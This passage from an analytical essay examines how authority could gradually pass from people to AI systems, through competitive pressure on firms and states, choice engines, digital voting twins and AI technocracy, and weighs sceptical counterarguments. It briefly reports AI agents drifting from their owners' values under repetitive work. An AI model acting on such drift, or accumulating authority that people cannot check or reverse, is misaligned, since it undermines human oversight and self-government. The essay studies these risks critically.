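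The result depends on several assumptions. The most important is that a firm gains from delegating mainly at its rival's expense. If AI were so good that both firms earned 5 when both delegated, each would still delegate, and neither would have anything to regret. People who welcome the handover expect something like that. University places in China look more like the trap, because better advice doesn't create more places. An applicant whose software finds an undervalued course gets in ahead of somebody else. Once every applicant has the software, that advantage is gone, but nobody can afford to stop using it. (Some of the benefit would survive, since good advice can also match students to subjects they like.)

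The example also assumes that nobody can enforce an agreement. If a regulator fined any firm more than 1 for delegating, each firm would earn more by keeping people in charge, whatever its rival did. With a fine of 1.5, a firm whose rival keeps people in charge earns 2.5 if it delegates and 3 if it doesn't. If the rival delegates, the firm earns 0.5 by delegating too and 1 by keeping people in charge.

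Finally, the firms choose only once. If they faced the same choice every year, each could promise to keep people in charge for as long as the other did. A firm that broke the promise would gain 1 in the first year and lose 1 in every later year, so breaking it wouldn't pay if the firm valued next year's profit at more than half of this year's. Such promises work for two patient firms that can see what the other is doing, but they work much less well when there are fifty firms, when one bad year means bankruptcy, or when a firm can secretly delegate decisions while still naming a person as the decision-maker.

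States have a harder time escaping competition than firms do, because no regulator stands above them. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that rely on human judgement in defence and economic planning to fall behind those that don't. They also warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may end up in the states whose people have the least influence. They quote MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote in a 2024 study of competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

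In the two-firm table, the firms themselves are worse off, so their owners have a reason to want a rule against delegating. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a case the table leaves out, in which the firms may do very well and the loss falls on workers and citizens who had no say in the decision. The owners would then lobby against the rule.

### Voluntary steps and a chosen result

Firm A's decision to delegate is voluntary in the ordinary sense, since nobody forces its directors, who understand the options and take the better one. But they don't choose the result, because firm A controls only its row in the table and the cell also depends on firm B. A result is chosen only if the people it affects could compare it with the alternatives and settle on it together, and the two firms never had that chance.

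People will probably defend a handover by pointing to the steps that led to it. They could say that customers preferred the faster service, employees accepted the new software, and voters elected the government that bought it. Yet all of this could happen in a society that would have rejected the outcome in a referendum. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) expects something similar in government, where officials could defend each step as a rational response to technical constraints. Sahoo's remedy is deliberate inefficiency, such as protecting budgets for long-term work and reserving major decisions for human deliberation. Whether a country could sustain this depends on whether its rivals do the same.

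A result that nobody chose isn't necessarily bad. Nobody chose the English language or the price of bread, and few people feel oppressed by either. The complaint about the two firms is that both would have preferred another result and neither could bring it about alone. To make the same complaint about a whole society, one has to show that people would have preferred to keep the decisions, which is harder than showing lower profits in a hypothetical table.

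### Doing without Harari's premises

This argument requires only that software help a firm win customers or an army win battles, which is much less demanding than telling a woman whom to marry. It therefore doesn't need most of Harari's six steps. It doesn't depend on whether people have free will, are algorithms or have a single inner self, and the software doesn't have to know anyone better than she knows herself.

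Harari treats economic uselessness and the transfer of authority as separate dangers. Kulveit and colleagues link them, arguing that people who are no longer needed lose the power to demand a say in decisions. The handover could therefore go ahead even if the machines served most people badly, whereas Harari's version depends on users who are satisfied, or at least believe they should be.

The competition argument depends on AI being good enough to replace people in nearly all the roles that give them leverage, and on those who hold back losing out to competitors. Both conditions are plausible in freight pricing or share trading. They are less plausible in marriage, since couples who choose each other without software aren't forced out by couples who use it. Competition therefore explains a handover by companies and governments much better than one by private individuals, except where individuals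 compete for something scarce, like a job or a university place.

### Losing autonomy to a machine that means well

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, describes a slow decline in autonomy that reaches private life too. He imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of human tasks by itself, and assumes it acts in humanity's best interests. People hand it small decisions because they are tired or busy, then larger ones because its decisions turn out better. Eventually it makes no sense for people to decide for themselves, because the results would be worse. At that point institutions also begin to favour the machine's decisions and resist human ones. People meanwhile lose skills, which makes it harder to return to making their own decisions.

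Krook compares the end state to a conservatorship, in which a judge gives a guardian power over a person's money and life. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Krook also imagines a self-driving car, designed to prevent harm, that won't take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. Even if the roads are dangerous, she can no longer decide that the party is worth the risk.

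Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Krook relies on free will. He first assumes that humans have it and that no reward can adequately compensate for losing autonomy. He supports this with the "happy slave" of American pro-slavery writing, whose supposed contentment did not justify slavery. But slave owners held people for their own profit, while the AGI he imagines has no self-interest, so the comparison gives his assumption too little support. People also often give up small amounts of autonomy for good reasons, as when they board a plane or go under anaesthetic. The assumption is much more convincing about a whole life than about a single day, but people could lose their autonomy over a whole life by giving it up one day at a time.

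Competition plays a smaller part in this account. A hermit with an AGI would face Krook's dilemma, because the machine's choices would be better than hers even if nobody else existed, whereas firm A faces its dilemma only because it competes with firm B. A treaty or a law could therefore relieve the pressure on firms and states, but it would not help the hermit, who would have to decide for herself that a somewhat worse life of her own was worth having.

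### How likely experts think it is

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method over three rounds, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. One of the risks was loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that diminish human control. In this risk, 127 of the experts claimed expertise.

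On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 5% or more for each of the 24 risks, including loss of agency, even if governments and companies took affordable precautions. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. Loss of agency was not among the five risks they rated most severe, but "competitive dynamics", meaning developers or states racing to build and deploy AI, was. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if current practice continues and 7% with precautions. That drop was one of the largest, which may mean the experts think racing can be restrained, but Saeri and colleagues point out that higher scores also have more room to fall.

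These figures are a poor measure of gradual disempowerment. Five years is a short time for a slow process, and Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds are easier to picture for attacks than for gradual social change. Both problems could make the estimate for loss of agency too low. The estimate could also be too high, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

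The written comments are more useful on this subject than the percentages. One expert feared that society would depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could simply switch them off when something went wrong. The expert also expected loss of agency to be badly neglected until 2030, although "all the leverage for avoiding the worst case scenarios" might lie in those years.

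## The case for letting better judges decide, and the objections to it

Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, but he also wants to survive. So he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be freed. He does beg, and few readers think the crew wronged him by tightening the ropes and sailing past.

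Philosophers use the term "precommitment" for binding yourself in advance because you expect to choose badly later. People who welcome handing decisions to algorithms can describe it as precommitment on a larger scale. A woman who knows that she overspends, or that she votes without reading anything, may decide that a machine would do better and put it in charge. That is itself a choice about her own life, and a friend who stopped her to protect her autonomy would be overriding it.

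### Choosing not to choose

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended this kind of choice for years. In *Choosing not to choose*, he points out that many people would rather not decide about their health or pensions, and might pay a trusted institution to decide for them. In *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* (2017), he argues that an institution that makes them choose anyway overrides their wishes, which is what people usually object to in paternalism.

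This is a good argument against banning the handover in the name of free choice, but it doesn't show that every handover leaves a person as free as Ulysses. He set the goal himself and knew when his judgment would be unreliable. His crew followed his order without forming a view about how he ought to live, and untied him afterwards. A student who gives a system standing authority over her education sets no end date and lets it work out what a good education is. If she objects at forty to what she agreed to at eighteen, she may have learned something since, and the system would need a way to distinguish that from a temporary lapse in judgment like the one Ulysses planned for.

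Precommitment is also riskier than ordinary delegation, because it works only if you can't cancel it. Ulysses gave up the power to cancel for an hour. John Stuart Mill defended people's freedom to make their own mistakes, but he thought this did not include the freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because that would end the freedom that justified the choice. Permanently handing every decision to a machine would come close to what Mill ruled out, however well the machine behaved.

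### Engines that leave the options open

A more recent proposal by Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World*, mostly avoids this problem, because people can keep every option they had. He describes "choice engines", which use some information about a person to recommend what to choose. For example, someone who wants a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge gets a short list. Sunstein suggests the engines could also help people choose dogs, tennis racquets and romantic partners.

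The case for using AI here is that uniform rules fit different people badly. Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels have more effect on people who already control their eating than on people who struggle to. The labels can fail the second group and also make them feel ashamed. An AI that could distinguish the two groups could leave the first alone and help the second. It could also correct for present bias, the tendency to weigh the present too heavily against the future. Sunstein's example is a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. If the savings come evenly, they cover the extra $800 within the first year, so most people who turn the car down for its price are probably making a mistake by their own standards.

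Sunstein admits that engines can be more or less paternalistic. A mild one offers a menu, a moderate one makes bad options harder to choose by adding extra clicks or an "are you sure?" message, and a highly paternalistic one forbids them. He also warns that a self-interested company could build an engine that exploits people's biases, and wants legal safeguards against this. In *Liberal AI* (2026) he argues that engines of the right kind respect both autonomy and dignity, because people remain free to choose something else.

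Brendan McCord disagrees with Sunstein. His reply, Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, distinguishes agency, the capacity to get what you want, from autonomy, which requires you to set the standards by which you judge your options. He borrows from Mill the idea that people develop judgement by using it. A choice engine steers people towards what they would choose if they had enough information and no biases, but the engine has to decide what counts as a bias. This hardly matters with the car, but it does for a man of 25 who spends his money on travel and saves nothing for retirement. He may be present-biased, or he may think that a year in South America is worth more at 25 than at 70. As with Harari's New Year's resolution, more data won't settle the matter, and if he always accepts the engine's answer, his priorities will gradually become the engine's. McCord thinks the man would experience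 this as self-improvement.

Sunstein could reply that the engine should show the man what he would have to live on at 70 and then follow his instructions. This would meet much of the objection, but he would have to do some of the thinking that the engine was supposed to save him. It also suggests that the engine's designers matter more than its intelligence, since a company paid by pension funds has no reason to build in that step.

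### Software representatives

Governments face a similar shortage of time and attention. César Hidalgo, a physicist by training who studies collective decisions, thinks this shortage explains why direct democracy has stayed small. His *Augmented Democracy* gives the example of Decide Madrid, a website where residents could help allocate tens of millions of euros. Madrid has millions of residents, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes.

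Hidalgo's solution is to give every citizen a software representative, or "digital twin", that predicts how she would vote on each bill before parliament. She chooses the algorithm from an open market, corrects its mistakes, and can replace it at any time. If everybody chose an algorithm that copied their local member of parliament, the result would be the system we have now. Hidalgo proposes only unofficial, non-binding experiments, and says he does not want to replace existing democracies.

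Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, describes a test of the idea with Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education, location and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It was also more accurate than assuming that left-wingers always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wingers Bolsonaro's.

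All six language models were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a degree than for those with one. These gaps matter more than average accuracy, because errors that favor one side don't cancel out in a large vote the way random errors tend to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 480 citizens on the left support a bill and 520 on the right oppose it. The twins correctly predict the votes of 80% of the left and 70% of the right. They cast 384 votes for the bill on behalf of the left and, by mistake, 156 on behalf of the right. The bill passes by 540 to 460, although most citizens oppose it.

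The models in the Brazilian test are several years old and had little information about each person. A twin that had read years of someone's messages would presumably do much better. But even a perfect prediction of what a citizen thinks today leaves out what she might think after debating the question. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* objects that nothing ensures the judgements a system detects came from informed debate among equals. Hidalgo answers that the twins' votes could start such debates. That seems right for an unofficial experiment, but much less so for a system whose votes become law before anyone has discussed them.

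The Stanford political economist Andy Hall has a broader version of the idea. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall (2026) uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens and institutions understand politics and act on it. He explicitly excludes a machine that solves politics for them. A citizen's AI delegate could watch council meetings, claim benefits she didn't know about, and suggest how to vote. It might even make policy alongside human supervisors.

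Hall acknowledges several problems with AI delegates. When his team gave AI agents repetitive work, the agents became more likely to express Marxist grievances, which is a problem if a delegate is supposed to keep its owner's values. In another experiment, an AI system matched professional advisers quite well on how to vote at shareholder meetings, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse its recommendation. He also asks what would happen if a citizen told her delegate to file a complaint against the company that runs it. He regards all of these as design problems to work out first where failure would do little harm, such as on school boards. The question of ownership looks harder than the others, because a company that can alter millions of delegates overnight has something close to the power of a single ruler, even if each delegate formally serves one citizen.

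### The magical decision box

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a Norwegian political theorist, goes further and defends government by AI, though only in what he calls a shallow way. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, builds the case on three premises:

1. The first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental values, and those values are the standard for judging policies.
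2. Society should carry out the policies that do best by that standard.
3. In certain areas of science, engineering and economics, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies.

To set aside technical doubts, he imagines a society that has found a magical decision box. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In careful tests, it far outperforms human experts, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He asks whether the society should use it.

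Sætra considers five objections: that people need to take part in politics, that government without participation lacks legitimacy, that machines can't be moral, that nobody understands their decisions, and that nobody is accountable for them. He usually replies by comparing government by algorithm with existing governments, under which most people take little part in politics and few voters understand monetary policy. On morality, he points out that a rule against computers making decisions that affect human wellbeing would also forbid self-driving cars. He thinks citizens might even take a larger part in politics, because it is easier to argue about values than about the details of a tax code.

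His conclusion holds only if people keep control of society's basic goals and there is a way to supervise the system and a fallback if it fails. He also concedes that a real system, unlike the box, comes from companies with their own values and a profit motive.

The division between goals and policies is the weakest part of the proposal. In Sætra's pandemic example, the system would base its response on how much risk a society tolerates, weighed against the economic costs. But few people know how much risk they tolerate until someone proposes a specific policy, such as closing their child's school. Voters often discover their values by arguing about policies, so taking policy decisions away from them would also remove one of the ways they work out their goals. The system would therefore have to consult voters fairly often, and the more often it did, the more it would resemble an adviser rather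 than a decision-maker.

### Incompetent voters

The American philosopher Jason Brennan starts from the faults of the present rulers. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) asks readers to imagine one jury that ignores the evidence and convicts, another that convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that nobody should have to submit to those verdicts, even if one of them happens to be correct. From this he draws a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to use force to take away people's life, liberty or property or seriously damage their prospects if the people who decided to do so were incompetent or morally unreasonable, or made the decision in an incompetent or unreasonable way.

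Elections also impose high-stakes decisions by force, so Brennan applies the same principle to voters. He concludes that most democracies should move towards epistocracy, rule by those who know most, and suggests a form in which citizens must pass an exam to vote. The usual defence of ignorant voters is that their errors cancel out in a large electorate, but Brennan replies that most theorists of democracy no longer think the mathematics behind this argument fits real elections.

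Brennan's argument that ignorant voters shouldn't rule over well-informed ones doesn't imply that humans should give way to a superintelligence. His principle sets a minimum standard of competence, and a jury that meets it doesn't become incompetent because a better jury is available. His argument also disqualifies bad rulers without giving anyone else the right to replace them.

One of Brennan's own examples makes the extension harder still. Sally knows nothing about the candidates, but she knows that her clever and reasonable sister supports one of them. Brennan grants that this may be enough to make Sally a competent voter, even though she would fail the exam. If every voter had an AI adviser that they knew was reliable, as Sally has her sister, the case for taking the vote away from ignorant people would mostly disappear, and good machine advice would be a reason to keep universal suffrage.

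### Authority as a service

A machine that makes better decisions does not necessarily have the right to decide. Brennan divides that right into legitimacy and authority. A ruler has legitimacy if it is morally permissible for the state to enforce the ruler's decisions, and authority if people have a duty to obey those decisions because the ruler made them.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who taught at Oxford, gave a useful account of how better judgement could create such a duty. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he treated authority as a service. Roughly, one party has authority over another if the second would follow the reasons she already has better by obeying the first than by deciding for herself. For instance, when two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, he should decide it on the reasons that already apply to them. Once he has decided, they can't reopen the case whenever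 they think he weighed something wrongly. His decision replaces their own weighing of the reasons, whereas advice would only add to it.

Raz also required that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself, and he thought people must be able to find out whether an authority passes the test.

Suppose a government needs a certain sum for hospitals, and a machine works out what each household should pay. A citizen already has good reason to contribute her fair share, but she can't calculate it alone because it depends on millions of other incomes and on how people react to the rates. If everyone paid what they thought fair, the hospitals would probably go unbuilt. She follows her own reasons better by paying the bill than by paying her own estimate, and not setting the rate herself doesn't make her life worse. A good machine would pass Raz's test here, just as a good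 finance ministry would.

The answer is less clear when the machine also has to decide how much growth to give up for more equality. Raz's test concerns the reasons people really have, whether or not they recognise them, so a machine that knew the correct balance could pass here as well. But while citizens can see whether the hospital money arrives, they would have no comparable way to check whether the machine had balanced growth and equality correctly. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that there is no established science of what goal such a system should optimise. Raz's test therefore supports something like Sætra's arrangement, in which the machine has authority over means and people decide the ends, and it faces the same difficulty of separating the two.

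For most people in liberal societies, part of the value of a marriage is that each partner chose the other. A machine that tells a woman to marry John might well predict her happiness better than she can. But John would have some reason to be hurt if he learned that she had preferred Paul and married John because the machine told her to. So a machine could fail Raz's test on marriage even if it were always right, though it could still advise her.

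Relying on this condition raises two difficulties. First, some people would happily let their parents arrange their marriage, and Raz gives no list of matters that are better decided by oneself. Someone has to draw up that list, and if the machine does, it sets the limits of its own authority. Second, the condition matters more with machines than with people. On Raz's account, human authority has gaps. In his example, an expert pharmacologist may have no duty to defer to the government about the safety of drugs. A superintelligence would know more than the pharmacologist too, so the main limit left on its authority would be the value of deciding for oneself.

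### "Who made you boss?"

David Estlund, an American philosopher who wrote *Democratic Authority* (2008), thinks that knowing more than others doesn't justify having power over them. Brennan summarizes Estlund's analysis of the case for epistocracy as three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some people know more of those answers than others, and this knowledge justifies giving them power over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two claims but calls the third the expert/boss fallacy. A nutritionist may know what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to force you to eat it.

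The nutritionist example favors Estlund because your diet is mostly your own business, whereas somebody has to set taxes. A citizen who lost the election can also ask what makes the majority boss, and Brennan asks this of each of his fellow voters. Estlund therefore needs a reason why majorities may rule and experts may not.

Estlund's reason is that nobody may hold power over others without a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, meaning roughly those of reasonable people. Reasonable people agree that some voters are more competent than others, but they won't agree on where to draw the line or who should draw it. They might also worry that those who pass an exam share some hidden bias that outweighs their knowledge. Estlund only has to show that a reasonable person could suspect such a bias, not that it exists.

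A machine seems even more open to this suspicion than a group of graduates, because a few companies trained it and nobody can fully inspect how it reasons. Defenders of machine rule could answer with a public record. If rival teams had audited the system for twenty years and its inflation forecasts were consistently better than the central bank's, it would become unreasonable to doubt its judgment about inflation. But there is no such record for abortion or immigration, where people disagree about what a good result would be.

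In another reply, Brennan accepts Estlund's requirement and admits that epistocracy seems to violate it, but argues that democracy with universal suffrage violates the competence principle and is more unjust. Someone could defend rule by a machine in the same way, as the lesser of two injustices. That argument is serious but more modest than it first appears, because its defender no longer claims that the machine has a right to rule.

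Another, simpler way to avoid Estlund's objection is for citizens to vote to put a machine in charge of interest rates, as they have put central bankers in charge, and to be able to vote to remove it later. The machine's authority would then come from the vote and would last only as long as citizens could reverse it.

### Blind deference and open reasons

The philosopher Cristina Lafont would ask what happens between those two votes. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues against proposals that try to improve political decisions by bypassing public opinion. Such proposals ask citizens for blind deference, which means obeying decisions they have no real control over. Citizens who do this can't see the laws as their own. Lafont adds that, in practice, policies can't get far ahead of public opinion because citizens have to carry them out. For example, an excellent vaccination plan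 will fail if half the public thinks it is a plot.

Lafont's opponents reply that everyone already defers blindly to judges, engineers and central banks. But much of that deference isn't completely blind, because journalists, opposition parties and other experts check those institutions, and citizens benefit from this criticism even if they never read it. The same critics could in principle check a machine that is only somewhat better than people. They would be far less useful against a superintelligence, because a human economist who disagreed with it would nearly always be wrong, and everybody would know it. Other AI systems might do the checking, but that would help only if they didn't have the same faults as the system they were checking.

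Even if a machine is the best judge of everyone's interests, that may not justify leaving people out of decisions. Defenders of democracy often argue that each person is the best judge of her own interests, and a sufficiently good machine would make that false. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* proposes the more modest principle that people should take part in deliberations about their interests even if they aren't the best judges of them. Similarly, a doctor asks her patient where it hurts, even though she knows more medicine.

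People also need reasons when a decision goes against them. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities. Her funding from Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor started using a proprietary algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. A court sided with her because the contractor had not disclosed which factors the algorithm used or explained her individual result.

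Sætra responds to complaints about opacity by saying that people can judge a system by its results, as politicians judge the work of economists whose mathematics they can't follow. That is a reasonable way to judge a whole tax system, but it doesn't help the woman in West Virginia. A system with good results on average can still make a terrible mistake in her case, and she can't show that it did unless she is given reasons. Brennan's argument about juries supports her. He says that a defendant who faces an incompetent verdict need not be satisfied to hear that the same jury decided all its other cases well.

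A superintelligence might be able to explain its decisions extremely well, which would remove much of this objection. But a system that capable could also give a convincing explanation for a decision it had made on other grounds. Citizens would need an independent way to check the explanation, or at least a right to appeal to someone else.

### A ruler that feels nothing

Andrew Sorota, who heads research at the office of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, thinks that explaining an algorithm's decisions isn't enough. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, he writes that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed." He draws on an idea that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama took from the philosopher Hegel, that people want recognition as well as comfort and safety. They want others to acknowledge them as free and equal, and in this account liberal democracy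 has lasted because it meets that need better than its rivals. Sorota thinks an algorithm can't meet it at all, because it can't respect or disrespect anyone.

Set out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. A ruler must be able to acknowledge citizens as equals.
2. Only a conscious being can acknowledge anyone.
3. Harari's superintelligent algorithms are not conscious.
4. So they can't rightfully rule, however well they govern.

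This objection would disqualify even a perfect machine, unlike the objections about bias or secrecy. But one could reply that constitutions and tax codes aren't conscious either. A woman whose vote counts the same as a billionaire's is recognised in a way, although the rule that makes their votes equal feels nothing. Sorota could say that people wrote that rule and apply it. But people could also be behind a machine, if citizens had adopted it by an equal vote and could remove it. They would then be recognising one another, using the machine only as an instrument.

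Suppose the machine does turn out to be conscious and sincerely respects every citizen, but it rules without elections and can't be dismissed. People would still have good reason to object, as they would to a kind and thoughtful dictator. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, explain that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never misuses it. Making the ruler conscious wouldn't solve this problem, but a machine that citizens could really control might avoid it, even without being conscious.

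That leaves less of the recognition argument than Sorota wants, though probably some of it survives. In the Netherlands, as he recounts, an automated system for policing welfare benefits helped produce false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families, and the scandal contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. The resignation didn't compensate the families, but they could see that someone had lost something over what happened to them. A machine can be shut down or replaced without losing anything it cares about. Sætra would make the manufacturer or a human council answer for its decisions. This could work as long as the council can actually overrule the machine. If its members can't follow the decisions and always approve them, they would be apologising for things they had no control over.

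## The case that people and institutions will keep authority

Simple formulas have predicted outcomes better than experts for at least seventy years, yet the experts have stayed in charge for most of that time. That record is one reason to doubt that authority will pass to machines.

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what will happen to a person, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. In the clinical method, an expert reads the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, a clerk puts the facts into a formula with fixed weights. Meehl's book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, covered about twenty studies that had tried both. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

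*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies and experts in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and the experts' training and experience made no measurable difference. The formulas' lead was larger when the evidence included an interview, where one might expect people to do best. People seem to be good at collecting facts about someone but poor at weighing them together.

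Fokkema, Smits and colleagues (2015) noted in *Connecting clinical and actuarial prediction with rule-based methods* that statistical methods were still not widely used in clinical practice. Clinicians have objected that formulas are dehumanising, that every patient is an individual, and that experts have knowledge that a formula leaves out. The interview results give little support to the last objection.

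So a better judge doesn't gain authority just by being better. Somebody has to give it up, and here the people who could have adopted the formula were the same people it would have overruled. Formulas were adopted much more widely where somebody else made that choice. A loan officer may dislike credit scores, but the bank's head office decides whether to use them. The clinicians' resistance also wasn't entirely a matter of principle. *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009) found that how much psychologists had discussed the issue in graduate school accounted for nearly all the other relationships in the study. Psychologists with different training might have behaved differently.

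Modern AI also differs from Meehl's formulas in ways that should worry a sceptic. A formula for predicting relapse did one job, and a patient had no use for it at home. She can ask a chatbot about her symptoms, her marriage or her tax return in ordinary language, without her doctor's permission. The size of the machine's advantage in accuracy may matter too. Nearly half the studies found formulas and clinicians about equally accurate, so a clinician who ignored the formula often lost nothing that anyone would notice. People would be more likely to notice the loss if the machine were right twice as often as the clinician.

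### Why institutions set the pace

The best-known sceptics about a rapid handover are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They predict that people and organisations will mostly stay in control, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work.

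The argument depends on separating four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations and laws then change to make good use of them. Each stage has its own limit on speed, so a laboratory can double a model's abilities in a year without speeding up a hospital's purchasing decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool made by the health-software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and sent doctors large numbers of false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because failures like this make institutions cautious and regulators add further checks.

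Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as judging whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of abuse. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. They rightly take this as evidence that new methods spread slowly. Less reassuringly, it also shows that institutions were willing to let fairly crude formulas influence very serious decisions about people who had little say in them.

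Their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains why they don't expect better AI to remove these limits on its own. Many of the limits lie outside the technology. A doctor who lets a chatbot decide on a treatment can face a malpractice claim, and upgrading the chatbot won't change that. Professional codes and medical device rules would also still apply. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of delaying its modernisation are obvious.

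In late 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated the position with a colleague in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects. For instance, AI might find promising drugs much faster, but the drugs would still have to go through clinical trials that take years.

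They still want the trials to change. They criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and ask whether regulators could accept more testing by computer simulation. That seems sensible, but it complicates the sceptical case. If slow institutions help keep people in charge, speeding them up may reduce people's control. A regulator who approves a drug largely because a model predicts it is safe has already let the model make part of the decision.

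Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's rapid improvement on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on long, open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Governing a country and choosing a husband are also very open-ended tasks. These findings are a reason to doubt that a machine *deserves* authority over such choices, though people could still give it that authority by mistake.

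### Cautious hospitals and bold doctors

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, thinks they focus on the wrong users. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, whatever the most cautious ones do. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions before it can install a sepsis tool, while a doctor can consult a chatbot with only a phone. The piece cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and one member of the group, a doctor, describes typing in a treatment plan and asking whether he has missed anything.

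Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites a much smaller figure from an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The gap between the two figures probably reflects different questions, and both figures are old by now. But neither suggests that doctors have given up the decision, and use can spread very fast with little change in who holds authority. The doctor checking his treatment plan is still at the first step on the scale from advice to standing authority.

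The AI Futures Project has a better point when it argues that working hours are the wrong measure of AI's influence. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited an estimate that generative AI took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of American working hours in 2024. The forecasters reply that an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have done roughly that, since its tariff rates matched a method that popular chatbots suggested. The government denied it. If it did happen, a chatbot supplied much of the decision even though the president kept all of his formal authority.

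*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of the big decisions about running a company. If that paraphrase is fair, people could stay in control of a firm while AI makes its decisions. The chief executive could still switch the system off, but whether he ever would depends on how his competitors are doing. The guide accepts that in fields such as legal services, competition can turn gains from AI into an arms race with little benefit to society. The sceptics therefore have a much stronger case that people will keep formal authority than that human judgement will prevail.

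### When people push back

So far the obstacles have mostly been things like liability, paperwork and habit, but people can also resist on purpose. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment almost completely neglect such resistance and include only feedback that makes disempowerment worse. Job losses, for example, weaken workers' bargaining power, but they could also counteract disempowerment by making people angry enough to organise, win an election and restrict the technology.

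Jedlička describes several ways this could happen. One is mobilisation, in which people with a shared grievance form a movement. American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI, and he thinks the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers. Another is reactance, psychologists' term for the urge to restore a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. He also expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. What people believe may matter more than the facts. If a company sacks staff because of bad management but the public blames AI, people will direct their anger at AI.

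Jedlička's historical examples are weaker than the mechanism. The Luddites broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The machines stayed, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the protests were often short-lived. These cases support his claim that major technological change rarely happens without resistance, but they don't show that objectors keep what they are defending.

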